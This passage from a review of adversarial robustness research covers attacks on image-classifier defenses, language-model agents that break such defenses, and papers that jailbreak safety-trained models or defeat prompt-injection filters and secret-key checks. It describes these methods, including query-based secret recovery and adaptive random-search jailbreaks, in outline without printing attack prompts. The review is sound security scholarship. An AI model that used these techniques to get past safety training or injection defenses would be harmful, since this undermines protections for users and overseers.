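*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann et al., 2022), also at NeurIPS, introduced a test of whether an attack is strong enough to evaluate a defense. The test modifies a defended network so that adversarial examples are certain to exist, then runs the attack from the defense's original evaluation on it. An attack that fails to find them is too weak to support any claim about the original network. The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defenses failed this test, and the stronger attacks that broke those defenses passed it.

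NeurIPS accepted these two papers largely because they explained failures that others had already exposed. A reviewer could use either method to question a defense paper without designing an attack. But Pintor and colleagues say that the last two remedies in the table are hard to automate, and that whether an attack is really adaptive remains mostly a matter of judgment.

### A reusable attack on detectors

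*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) dealt with the detectors that AutoAttack handles badly. An attacker has to fool both the classifier and the detector, usually by minimising a weighted sum of two losses, one for each. With the wrong weight, the search keeps lowering the detector's loss even though the detector already accepts the image, while the classifier still labels it correctly.

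They proposed working on only one of the two at a time. A simple version changes the image to fool the classifier until the label is wrong, and then switches to the detector. A second version also removes the part of each step that would disturb the other target. If L is the classifier's loss and g the detector's score, the attack on the classifier follows the direction

$$d=\nabla L-\frac{\nabla L\cdot\nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g .$$

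Suppose an image has only two pixels, the gradient of the classifier's loss L is (3, 1), and the gradient of the detector's score g is (0, 2). Subtracting the part of the first gradient that lies along the second leaves (3, 0). A small step in that direction changes the loss and leaves the score almost unchanged.

Bryniarski and colleagues tested four detectors from security, vision and general AI conferences. Attackers could change each colour value by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each detector wrongly rejected 5% of clean images. The attack success rate rose from 2% in the original paper to 100% for one detector, and from at most 13% to 83% for another. It reached 93% and 98.8% for the other two. When the limit was raised to 0.031, about 8/255, every attack succeeded. The evidence is a little weaker for the detector with the 98.8% result, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt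 it with a small neural network in place of the original classifier.

ICLR accepted the paper as a poster in 2022. Its attack is new, takes only a few lines of code and might help automated tools deal with detectors. The authors discourage others from applying it blindly, and their results support the warning. Against one detector, the simple version succeeded on 83% of images and the more elaborate version on 37%.

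### Can language models break defenses unaided?

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether a language model could do all the work required for an attack paper. They started with 612,495 preprints and used a simple text classifier, GPT-4o and then their own reading to narrow these to 211 papers with distinct defenses and public code. Most of the code would not run after several hours' work, but they got the defenses from 46 papers running, for a total of 51 implementations. For comparison, they added 24 defenses that Google had rewritten as clean, readable exercises for a self-study course.

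The model receives the defense's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it can change them, and has to return altered images. It succeeds if the defense's accuracy falls below half its accuracy on clean images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises and 13% of the real implementations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke fewer of the exercises (54%) but more of the real implementations (21%). In the ICML version of *AutoAdvExBench*, published in July 2025, Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real implementations, and a combination of several agents broke 87% and 37%. ICML gave the paper an oral presentation.

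Much of the gap came from trouble with ordinary programming rather than with understanding defenses. Of the 51 real implementations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned only 31 into a working function from images to class probabilities, obtained gradients for 22, and broke 11. Half of its 40 failures therefore came at the first step, before the attack itself began. None of the models tested in the earlier version broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old release of the software library TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that the release lacks. The remaining failures look more like errors of judgment. In one case, the model replaced a missing gradient with the sum of the pixels, which is a valid calculation but useless to an attacker.

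Adaptive attacks need judgment, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded from this that nobody could automate them. For language-model defenses, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) observes that human experts still find attacks that automated methods miss. But an agent attacking an image-classifier defense has a great advantage, because it can check each attempt by measuring accuracy and can go through many bad ideas to find one that works. The best score of 37% also comes from mid-2025 models, and today's much stronger models would probably do considerably better, especially at getting old code to run.

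Results on a related problem support that expectation. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) set coding agents to improve algorithms for attacking language models. The agents outperformed more than 30 existing methods, mainly by recombining and tuning them, and rarely produced a new idea. Recombining known techniques can be enough, since Croce and colleagues broke nine defenses that way. However, people chose the quantity for the agents to minimise, and that choice is often the hard part of attacking a detector.

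### Testing a defense before acceptance

If agents can carry out routine breaks, a conference could run an agent on every defense paper before accepting it. The runs in *AutoAdvExBench* cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense in model fees. Such a check would probably have caught the ensemble defense from the 2020 study, which lost most of its accuracy when PGD took more and larger steps. The check would require working code at submission, though, and the researchers could get code running for only 46 of the 211 papers in the benchmark.

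Someone would also have to check the agent's successes. The benchmark applies the same perturbation limit to every defense on a dataset, 8/255 for CIFAR-10, but a break has to respect the limit in the defense's own paper. Carlini and colleagues warn that a success in their benchmark is not a definitive break, because they may have simplified some defenses or chosen poor settings. Careful researchers can easily make such mistakes, as the faulty copy of stochastic activation pruning had shown in 2018.

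A failed automated attack would be harder to interpret. Reviewers might treat it as proof that the defense is robust, and authors who could run the same program themselves would have a reason to adjust the defense until it passed. An attack can also fail because the tool is unsuitable. *AutoDojo*, an automated test from 2026 for defenses against prompt injection, raised attack success against many of them, but *APEX* (2026) reports that AutoDojo added little to the original attacks in one setting, and *APEX* omits that setting from its own stress tests.

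Automation would make it harder to publish an attack on a single defense. Carlini and colleagues already say that researchers don't usually regard such an attack as a "research contribution", and that published attack papers tend to identify failures common to many defenses. An author who breaks a defense by hand would have to show something more, such as why the standard tools fail on it or which other defenses share the flaw. The attack on k-winners-take-all would still meet that standard, because it succeeded where AutoAttack fell short and explained why the defense had looked strong. A break that needs only more PGD steps might not need a paper, since researchers can record it on a leaderboard that lists the best known accuracy for each defense.

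## Short papers that break a single defense: honeypots, AI-Guardian and SABRE

Between 2020 and 2024, Carlini wrote three short papers that each broke one defense accepted at a leading security conference. The attacks needed few new techniques, and as far as the public record shows, all three papers are still preprints. They suggest that a sound refutation may remain a preprint if it has little else to offer reviewers.

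### Honeypots

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, proposed deliberately giving a network a weakness. During training, they add a faint pattern, called a trapdoor, to some images and teach the network to give all these images the same label. An attacker who later follows the gradient towards that label tends to find this shortcut, and the resulting image produces much the same activity inside the network as the trapdoor does. A detector stores the trapdoor's average activity as a "signature" and rejects any input whose activity is too similar. With a trapdoor for every label, the detector caught at least 94% of adversarial images from six standard attacks while rejecting 5% of clean images.

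CCS, a leading computer-security conference, accepted the paper in 2020. Carlini then offered to test the defense, and Shan and colleagues gave him early access to their code. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) reports the results as an AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The defense had an AUC of at least 0.97 against earlier attacks and 0.76 against the strongest adaptive attack its designers had tried, which could make changes 6.3 times larger.

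Carlini first used the usual weighted sum of two losses, which reduced the detector's AUC to 0.46. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formulation without success, and Carlini could not explain why it worked for him. He then attacked the classifier and the detector in turn, using an early form of orthogonal projected gradient descent. This reduced the AUC to 0.02, meaning that the detector nearly always gave the adversarial image a lower suspicion score than the clean one.

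Hiding the signature did not help. The defense works only if adversarial images resemble the trapdoor, so an attacker can estimate the signature by averaging the network's activity over a batch of adversarial images.

Carlini recorded every keystroke of his work, which took two and a half hours from first opening the code to the final break. He says the attacks in the 2020 study of thirteen defenses took about as long. The recording makes it hard to argue that a proper test would have taken the defense's designers too long, although a beginner would have needed more time.

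Shan and colleagues responded unusually well. They added a section to the CCS paper with Carlini's name in the heading, and wrote that his attacks "effectively break" the basic defense. On MNIST, an attacker who knew the signature succeeded nearly 90% of the time. The success rate fell to about 40% when the detector compared only a random 5% of the network's units, but they described this fix as preliminary. Readers of the CCS paper therefore learn about the break, while readers of the abstracts of the broken ICLR 2018 defenses do not. Shan and colleagues were able to add the section because Carlini approached them after the paper was accepted but before the final version was due.

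Carlini wrote in his own paper that breaks which amount to "apply gradient descent" offer few general lessons, and reviewers had said much the same about his distillation attack in 2016. But Bryniarski and colleagues developed the method in his paper into a reusable attack on detectors, and attack success on Honeypots rose from 2% to 100%. Their description of the defense includes the random choice of units, so they had apparently broken the amended version as well, and its designers confirmed the result.

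The preprint also contains a small mistake that a reviewer might have caught. Its formula for making the steps orthogonal divides by the wrong quantity, so the steps are exactly orthogonal only if the two gradients have the same length. The measured AUC does not depend on how Carlini described the step, but a reader who copied the formula would get a slightly different attack.

### AI-Guardian

In *AI-Guardian*, Zhu, Zhang and Chen (IEEE S&P 2023) also planted a pattern in a network, but they kept it secret and added it to every input. They reported that this cut the attack success rate from 97.3% to 3.2%, with hardly any loss of accuracy on clean images.

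The defense has three secret parts: a mask M, which marks the pixels to keep, a pattern Z, which fills the others, and a permutation P, which shuffles the labels. If f is the network, the defended classifier g is

$$t(x)=M\cdot x+(1-M)\cdot Z,\qquad g(x)=P^{-1}\big(f(t(x))\big).$$

Suppose P turns 3 into 7. The network learns to label an ordinary 3 as "3" and a 3 with the pattern as "7". When the network is used, the server adds the pattern to the image, gets the answer "7" and translates it back to "3". An attacker can see the network's parameters but not the three secrets, so images that fool the network alone should fail once the server adds the pattern.

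The defense is therefore only as good as its secrecy. The 2019 guidelines allow a defender to keep a secret if queries do not reveal it, but the AI-Guardian paper never tested this. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered the secrets one at a time:

- **The mask.** He changed one pixel at a time and checked whether the defended model's output changed. If it didn't, the pattern covers that pixel. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so this takes 785 queries.
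- **The permutation.** In the example, the network has learned that a certain small change turns a 3 into a 7. Pushing a 3 towards "7" is therefore much easier than pushing it towards any other wrong label. Ten steps of PGD for each pair of classes were enough to find the easy ones, with no queries to the defended model.
- **The pattern.** He used gradient descent to find the Z that reproduced the defended model's answers, and could reuse answers from the first stage.

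Carlini tried this on 100 models with different secrets and recovered every part correctly each time. An attacker who knows the secrets can attack the complete classifier. On the official MNIST models, with changes limited to 0.25 per pixel, his attack produced the wrong label he had chosen 92% of the time and reduced accuracy to 0%. He also says that robustness fell from a claimed 98% to 8%. The 8% is apparently the share of attempts that did not produce the chosen label, so 0% is the figure to compare with other robust accuracies. AI-Guardian's designers acknowledged that the attack fooled their defense.

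Carlini came up with the ideas for the attack, and GPT-4 wrote the code from his instructions, though he fixed some simple bugs by hand. GPT-4 implemented his bad ideas as readily as his good ones, and he was sure he could have written the code faster himself. The experiment showed that a language model could program an attack once an expert had worked it out. By 2025, the agents that Carlini and colleagues tested could both devise and program successful attacks on a minority of real defenses.

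The use of GPT-4 also gave the paper a second subject, language models. Its abstract begins with them and introduces AI-Guardian as a case study. Carlini may have thought the break too minor for a paper of its own, but he does not say so.

He says he chose this defense because a top security conference had accepted it and because it was "obviously insecure". Zhu and colleagues had reported that an attacker who could replace the central 90% of an image would succeed less than 15% of the time, although nearly all of an MNIST digit lies in that area. They also reported a success rate of about 30% when the attacker could change each pixel by 2 or more, although pixel values range only from 0 to 1, so a limit of 1 lets the attacker replace any image with any other.

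### SABRE

A year later, IEEE S&P accepted another defense with impossible results. *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) tries to remove adversarial noise by filtering an image's frequency spectrum and then reconstructing the image. In a blog post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) points out two warning signs that reviewers could have seen without running any code.

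The first is that the defense kept over 60% accuracy on MNIST when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.5. As with the error-correcting codes in the 2020 study, such an attacker can turn every image grey, so any accuracy above about 10% means the test was faulty. The 2019 guidelines had already made this point.

The second is that accuracy was higher under attack (94%) than without an attack (83%). Diallo and Patras replied that their defense removes noise from the input, which improves accuracy. That might explain why altered images did well, but it does not make the evaluation sound. As Carlini answers, an attacker can always leave the image unchanged, which would have been a stronger attack than the ones in the paper.

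The cause was a bug in the evaluation code. BPDA substitutes an approximate gradient for one that is missing or useless, but Diallo and Patras had applied it to a step whose real gradient worked better. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) removed the bug by changing one line, and accuracy fell to 0%.

Diallo and Patras replied that the code they had released was incomplete, and published a new version with an extra component that rounds pixel values. This time the evaluation did not use BPDA, which is necessary for attacking a defense that rounds its inputs. Carlini added BPDA with another one-line change and broke the new version too.

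In the line of code he printed, the coarseness of the rounding depends on the attacker's limit. At 0.3, the usual limit for MNIST, the code rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. This could give some real protection on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white and a change of 0.3 can't push a black pixel past the midpoint. At the CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, the code rounds to one decimal place, and many pixels in a colour photograph lie close to a rounding boundary. Diallo and Patras said the repair needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10.

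Carlini writes that he emailed Diallo and Patras six times in six weeks for details of that adjustment and then asked the conference's program chairs for help, without result. He published his findings on 6 May 2024, about two weeks before the conference. Three weeks later, Diallo and Patras sent him new code that differed from the previous version by about 300 lines, and he broke it by disabling one line.

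They mainly argued that the missing component was not fundamental to the method, and that a conference paper had no room for every detail. Carlini accepts that released code may contain bugs, especially after being tidied for publication. But he argues that the component cannot be both unimportant and the reason his attack fails. If it is unimportant, the defense is insecure without it, and if it is necessary, the paper should have described it. He seems right, because accuracy without the component was 0%.

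The exchange also shows a difficulty in publishing a break. An attack refutes a particular defense, and here the defense changed after each attack. Carlini could have waited for a final version, but readers would judge the method by the paper IEEE S&P had accepted, which could no longer change. Testing the later versions was useful mainly because it showed that the first bug was not the only flaw.

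### Breaks by other researchers

Researchers other than Carlini also wrote such papers. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed training a network to give similar logits to the clean and adversarial versions of an image. They claimed the best results to date on ImageNet, including 27.9% accuracy against attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label with changes of up to 16/255. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) reduced this to 0.6% with ordinary PGD. Raising the number of attack steps in the defense's own test code from 20 to 100 had alone lowered accuracy considerably.

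Engstrom and colleagues also offered an explanation for the defense's failure. Standard adversarial training, as Madry and colleagues formulated it, trains on the worst allowed version of each image. Logit pairing trains partly on clean images, and its adversarial images are weaker because they are made to target a chosen wrong label. The network's loss became bumpier around some images, so PGD needed more steps to find adversarial images, but they still existed. A second paper, *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), reached the conclusion in its title. Both were workshop papers.

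Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. As with SABRE, the attackers had tested what was available, and readers could not check the original claim on anything else.

In 2024, a defense called "Ensemble everything everywhere" drew interest because attacks on it produced meaningful pictures. When an unlimited attack started from a blank image and aimed for "cat", it produced cat-like features, which earlier researchers had seen mainly in robust networks. The defense gives the network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers with a rule called CrossMax. For each class, CrossMax rescales the layers' scores and uses the third-highest, so a few fooled layers should not decide the answer.

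In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that CrossMax and the noise were masking the gradients. AutoAttack left 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and plain PGD with 500 steps left 54.0%. They then replaced CrossMax with a simple average, made adversarial images on this easier network and tested them on the original, which reduced accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over the noise lowered it to 27.5%, and using more steps and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy fell from 47.9% to 13.8%. They used only 100 test images, but the drops are far larger than the uncertainty of two or three points.

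The first version of their preprint did not contain a valid break. Its attack ran in several stages and measured the allowed change at each stage from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the changes could be up to ten times too large. Preprints are checked only if someone chooses to check them. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's designers, had the strongest motive to do so, and he found the bug. In the corrected version, they thank him, include an independent evaluation by a second group, and recommend saving the finished images and checking them against the limit with a separate program. The defense still failed after the correction.

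### Where the breaks appeared

| Defense | Where the defense appeared | Where the break appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | CCS 2020 | Preprint; results also in the CCS paper |
| AI-Guardian | IEEE S&P 2023 | Preprint |
| SABRE | IEEE S&P 2024 | Preprint and blog post |
| Adversarial logit pairing | Preprint | Workshop papers |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | Preprint | Preprint |

In the first three rows, the claim passed peer review and the separate paper refuting it did not. There is no sign that Carlini submitted the refutations, so this does not show that reviewers rejected them. He called the SABRE attack "so simple as to be entirely uninteresting", and he wanted to act quickly because the conference was approaching.

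A broader refutation can do better in peer review. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu argued against the family of defenses that use image-generating diffusion models to clean the input before classification. They offered a proof that gradient attacks work by misdirecting the diffusion model, and blamed earlier results in the defenses' favour on inaccurate gradients and poor testing. The paper apparently appeared at NeurIPS in 2025. A paper that breaks one defense with known methods makes no such general claim, though it may correct the record just as effectively. Some researchers have proposed giving such corrections a formal place at conferences.

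### Why reviewers accept weak defenses

*Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020), an essay that accompanied the study of thirteen defenses, gives three causes. The first is that testing a defense is hard, especially for researchers trained in machine learning, who are not used to thinking like an attacker. Most of the thirteen papers contained a sincere attempt at an adaptive attack, which supports this explanation.

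The second is a shortage of qualified reviewers. He estimated that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS each received between 50 and 100 defense papers at their most recent meetings. If one in three reviewers of such papers can judge an evaluation properly, and each paper gets three reviewers at random, the chance that none of them is qualified is (2/3)³, or about 30%. About 30 out of 100 defenses would then have no qualified reviewer. Area chairs try to find suitable reviewers, which should lower the number, but even a few such cases are enough for a conference to accept a broken defense every year.

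The third cause is that authors gain nothing by breaking their own work. Carlini thinks that someone who spends six months on a defense and then finds an attack that defeats it has nothing to publish, because "people don't accept negative results". He does not accuse anyone of testing badly on purpose, but good tests take time, and an author with a deadline has little reason to run one that can only make the paper unpublishable. If he is right, the low value that reviewers put on breaks also makes defenses worse, because it discourages the people best placed to find flaws early.

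These causes explain the honeypots case better than the two later ones. A reviewer needs no special experience to see that a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 can't usefully change by 2. In his 2024 post, Carlini concluded that the IEEE S&P reviewers were either unable to do the job or too overworked to do it properly, and he compared the results to a proof that P = NP when N = 1. He also felt bad about criticising volunteers, and several people he respects had tried to talk him out of it.

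By then he thought that hundreds or perhaps thousands of people could break such defenses, and he was surprised that dozens weren't racing to do it. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next one at a top security conference before he did. Lack of motivation had therefore become part of the reason so few people did this work. A researcher who can break a defense in an afternoon still has to check the attack, write it up and deal with the defense's designers, and may end up with a preprint that earns little credit.

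Carlini also complains in the essay that, as far as he could tell, reviewers accepted defense papers only if they claimed high accuracy against every kind of attacker, and rejected good papers that assumed a more restricted attacker. He thinks this rewards false claims, since nearly every paper that makes such a broad claim is wrong. He names no rejected papers, so readers cannot check the complaint, and there are exceptions. ICLR accepted cascade adversarial training in 2018 with a reported accuracy of only 16%, and AI-Guardian was accepted even though it assumed an attacker who did not know its secrets. But AI-Guardian still reported very strong results, and it would have had much less to offer if it had also reported how easily queries reveal those secrets.

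### Reviewer load since 2020

Conferences have grown much larger since that essay. ICLR 2026 received 19,525 valid submissions and accepted 27.4% of them. Its 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each. Judging by the honeypots recording, an expert would need the code and another two and a half hours to attack one defense. ICLR also ran two detectors on all the reviews and warned area chairs about those that both flagged as written entirely by a language model.

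Discussion was also disrupted that year when someone exploited a flaw in the review website and released the identities of many authors and reviewers. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. The organisers froze the discussion, reset the scores to their values before the rebuttals and had new area chairs judge how each case would have ended. Reviewers who disagreed therefore lost the discussion stage, which had helped the paper on thirteen defenses in 2020.

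A qualified reviewer also has more literature to know. Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples had reached 13,697 entries by September 2025. A continuation by Waseda University (2026) added 2,806 in the following year, 226 of them in August 2026. A program selects the papers from their text, and many are about related subjects such as poisoned training data or prompt injection, so this is not a count of defenses. But even if only one paper in ten proposed a defense, an expert would need about 700 hours a year to test them all at the pace of the honeypots recording.

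## Attack papers on language-model defenses, 2024 to 2026

By 2025, much of the research on adversarial attacks had moved from image classifiers to language models. Defenses for these models are meant to stop jailbreaks or prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in an email, web page or file that the model will read, hoping it will follow them and, for instance, send private data to a stranger. Two papers attacking such defenses passed peer review, one at a machine-learning conference and the other at a security conference.

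### Simple attacks on safety-trained models

In April 2024, three researchers at the Swiss university EPFL posted *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024). Francesco Croce had co-designed AutoAttack, and all three had worked on the RobustBench leaderboard. They mainly targeted refusal training, which guides a model towards answers that people judge safe and teaches it to refuse harmful requests (EPFL, *Can we convince AI to answer harmful requests?*).

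Andriushchenko and colleagues combined a prompt template, sometimes adapted to a particular model, with an automated random search. Square Attack, which is part of AutoAttack, uses a similar search on images. The search on language models used the probabilities that some models return with their output. Anthropic's Claude models did not return them, so the researchers used other attacks on those models, including one that exploited a feature of the programming interface.

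"Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks," by Andriushchenko and colleagues, first appeared as a poster at an ICML 2024 workshop on AI safety. That version reported a success rate of "nearly 100%" on eight models, with GPT-4 judging whether each attack had worked. ICLR published the paper in 2025. Its abstract then gave a rate of 100% on twelve models, from small open ones such as Mistral-7B to GPT-4o, and on all the Claude models. These results are for models from 2023 and 2024 and are not evidence about the models that replaced them.

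Only one of the named targets, R2D2, was the kind of defense that earlier attack papers had studied. This model, from the jailbreak benchmark HarmBench, had been adversarially trained against an automated attack called GCG, and it failed as completely as the others. The other models relied on their developers' own safety training, and there was usually no defense paper with a stated threat model and success rate to refute. The paper is therefore closer to a vulnerability report than to the 2020 study of thirteen defenses. Reviewers also did not have to decide whether each attack had stayed within another paper's threat model.

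The title advertises the simplicity of the attacks, which Euro S&P reviewers had held against the distillation attack in 2016, but ICLR accepted the paper. The ICLR reviews were not available, so it is unknown whether any reviewer complained about novelty. Besides the jailbreaks, the paper used the same kind of search to find hidden trigger strings in deliberately poisoned models, an approach that won first place in a competition. It also concluded that different models have different weaknesses and that an attacker has to adapt to each. A reviewer who thought the jailbreaks unsurprising could have accepted the paper for either reason. In March 2026, the website Paper Digest ranked it tenth among the most influential papers of ICLR 2025. Such rankings are weak evidence, but this one suggests that the paper found readers.

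### How Nasr and colleagues chose twelve defenses

The second paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, posted in October 2025, is much more like the 2020 study. Its fourteen authors include Milad Nasr of OpenAI, Carlini (by then at Anthropic) and Tramèr (now at ETH Zürich). They tested twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection and got past all of them, most more than 90% of the time. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defenses were near zero.

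Nasr and colleagues consider the testing of language-model defenses "strictly worse" than that of image defenses a decade earlier. Defense authors often reuse a fixed list of old attack prompts, which a new defense can easily block, or run a generic automated attack without adapting it.

They picked the twelve to cover a wide range of techniques. Unlike Tramèr and colleagues in 2020, they did not limit the choice to papers from leading conferences, and the twelve include commercial products and a technique from a web page. The defenses belong to four families:

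- **Prompting.** The developer adds instructions or markers to the prompt. Prompt sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model does not lose track of it.
- **Training.** The developer trains the model on examples of attacks so that it learns to resist them.
- **Filtering.** A separate classifier reads the text going into or out of the model and blocks whatever looks like an attack.
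- **Secret knowledge.** The defense runs a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. DataSentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the key does not come back. This is close in spirit to the honeypots defense for images.

Nasr and colleagues left out an important group, "plan-then-execute" defenses. In these, the assistant settles its list of actions before it reads any outside text, so planted text cannot add an action to the list. They excluded this group because their attack was certain to fail in most of the test scenarios. They add that such defenses suit only some tasks and make an assistant noticeably less useful. Five of the attack paper's fourteen authors, including Carlini and Tramèr, also helped design CaMeL, one of the excluded defenses. The reason for the exclusion is sound and they state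 it openly, though only in an appendix. But because of the exclusion, the failure of all twelve tested defenses is not evidence that every published defense fails.

### What the attacks achieved

| Defense | Family | Venue in the attack paper's reference list | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | none | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompting | none (web page) | 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | none | 98% |
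| Circuit Breakers | Training | NeurIPS 2024 | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | none | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | none | 96% |
| Protect AI detector | Filtering | none (released model) | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filtering | none | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filtering | ACL 2025 | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filtering | none (Google product) | 90% |
| DataSentinel | Secret knowledge | IEEE S&P 2025 | over 80% |
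| MELON | Secret knowledge | ICML 2025 | 89% |

The figures for Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, MELON and the four filters are for an assistant built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The DataSentinel figure measures how accurately the model carried out the attacker's task instead of the user's. Because the benchmarks differed between defenses, the table doesn't show which defense is best.

The results depend more on the underlying model than the headline suggests. With GPT-5 Mini, the automated search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defense, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defenses make a system no more robust. That fits their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a drop from 75% to 47% is large for a test with about 80 cases. They say that single runs of the search vary a lot and that a bigger budget would probably defeat GPT-5 Mini too. They may be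 right, but they did not test a bigger budget.

Some of the low starting figures can also mislead. Nasr and colleagues say that the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against the prompting defenses, but that figure comes from combining Spotlighting with Meta SecAlign, a model that its developers had already trained to resist prompt injection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so even the weak test had shown that the defense did very little on that model.

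PIGuard resisted attacks best of the four filters, but with it in place the assistant on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. The Protect AI detector reduced task completion just as much and stopped fewer attacks. Nasr and colleagues write that all the filters substantially harmed usefulness, but by their own figures PromptGuard lowered task completion by only about two percentage points on this model.

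MELON runs the assistant a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, and raises an alarm if the assistant takes the same actions in both runs. On the open model Llama-3.3-70B, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without a description of how it worked, and 95% of the time with full details from the paper and code. Which figure is fairer depends on what a defender may keep secret. By the standard of the 2019 guidelines, it is the 95% figure, because MELON's design is public.

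### What human attackers added

People had always attacked image classifiers by writing programs, since nobody can work out by hand which pixels to change, but anyone who can write can attack a language model. Nasr and colleagues therefore held an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people tried to plant text that would make a simulated assistant do something its user had not asked for, without knowing whether a defense was present. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 40 challenges.

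People as a group succeeded in all 29 scenarios that both they and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario while the search had a single run of at most 800 tries. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. Most of the human advantage therefore seems to come from the number and variety of people, and running the search many times might reproduce some of it.

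The detailed results, which cover five of the twelve defenses, also show how rarely a given attempt worked. Without a defense, 5.8% of submissions succeeded against one assistant built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With MELON, the rate rounds to 0.0%, or fewer than one submission in 2,000. MELON still failed under the rule that a single success is enough, but a reduction of that size could be useful to a company that can block an account after a few suspicious attempts.

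The rates are too noisy to support much more than that. Spotlighting appeared to make Gemini 2.5 Flash more vulnerable, raising the attack success rate from about 29% to 44%. Participants earned more points for shorter texts, so many kept submitting after succeeding, and different challenges may have attracted different people.

### What the paper asks of future evaluations

The authors want defense researchers to assume an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power. They do not count a defense as secure if a cluster of processors can beat it in a day. They consider automated attacks a necessary but not sufficient test, and they warn against designing defenses around their own attacks, for the same reason that Croce and Hein called AutoAttack a minimum. They advise academics to spend some time trying to break a new defense by hand, since its designers are often best placed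 to find its weaknesses, and then to release the code with a simple way for other people to try. They ask companies to keep employing human attackers and to tell those attackers exactly which defenses are in place.

Researchers can try to break their own defense by hand without special equipment. A competition with 500 participants is beyond most university groups, and a reviewer could hardly demand one. The automated search is a more realistic requirement. When it succeeded against a defended assistant on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed between 14 and 46 tries, depending on the defense. Reviewers could reasonably ask for a test of that size.

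### A security conference as the venue

The USENIX Security Symposium, a leading security conference, accepted the paper for its August 2026 meeting. In 2016, a Euro S&P reviewer told Carlini and Wagner that an attack on a neural network was not a security paper. Ten years later, USENIX's call for papers lists adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injection as suitable subjects, though USENIX rejects machine-learning work with no relevance to the wider security community. It also requires every paper on machine-learning security to include a threat model, which Reviewer 2 had found missing from the 2020 study.

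The USENIX Security call also invites replication papers that "verify, refute, or refine prior technical results", and asks authors to flag them. It is not public whether Nasr and colleagues used this category, and their paper would also have qualified as ordinary research. The general criteria for submissions are originality, relevance, correctness and clarity, so a reviewer could still have objected that the attacks were old.

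The reference list gives a peer-reviewed venue for four of the twelve defenses. Two appeared at machine-learning conferences, one at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, and one at IEEE S&P, where security experts reviewed it. Four is a minimum, since reference lists often cite the preprint of a paper that later appeared elsewhere. Several of the other defenses, such as Google's Model Armor, are products or released models that do not depend on a conference's approval. Describing the paper as security researchers correcting the mistakes of machine-learning conferences would therefore oversimplify it.

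Nasr and colleagues probably chose a security conference because their argument suits that audience. In their conclusion, they argue that testing these defenses has more in common with computer security, where experts design each attack by hand for a particular system, than with research on adversarial images. Nobody has reported that a machine-learning conference rejected the paper.

### Replies and awards

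None of the twelve defense teams appears to have published a reply to *The Attacker Moves Second*, and the paper does not seem to have won an award. In 2020, by contrast, nearly all the defense teams had confirmed the results. The ethics statement in *The Attacker Moves Second* mentions telling the companies that supplied models for the competition, but it does not mention the defense teams.

Some of those people had also worked on attacks. Chawin Sitawarin, who built the automated search, co-wrote StruQ, and Sander Schulhoff, who helped organise the competition, wrote the web page on prompt sandwiching. By signing the attack paper, each in effect accepted that a defense he had worked on or recommended does not hold. David Wagner, who had broken defensive distillation with Carlini, co-wrote both StruQ and Meta SecAlign. Andriushchenko helped design Circuit Breakers, which was broken in every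 test a few months after ICLR published his own attack paper. Experience in breaking defenses evidently does not enable researchers to build lasting ones.

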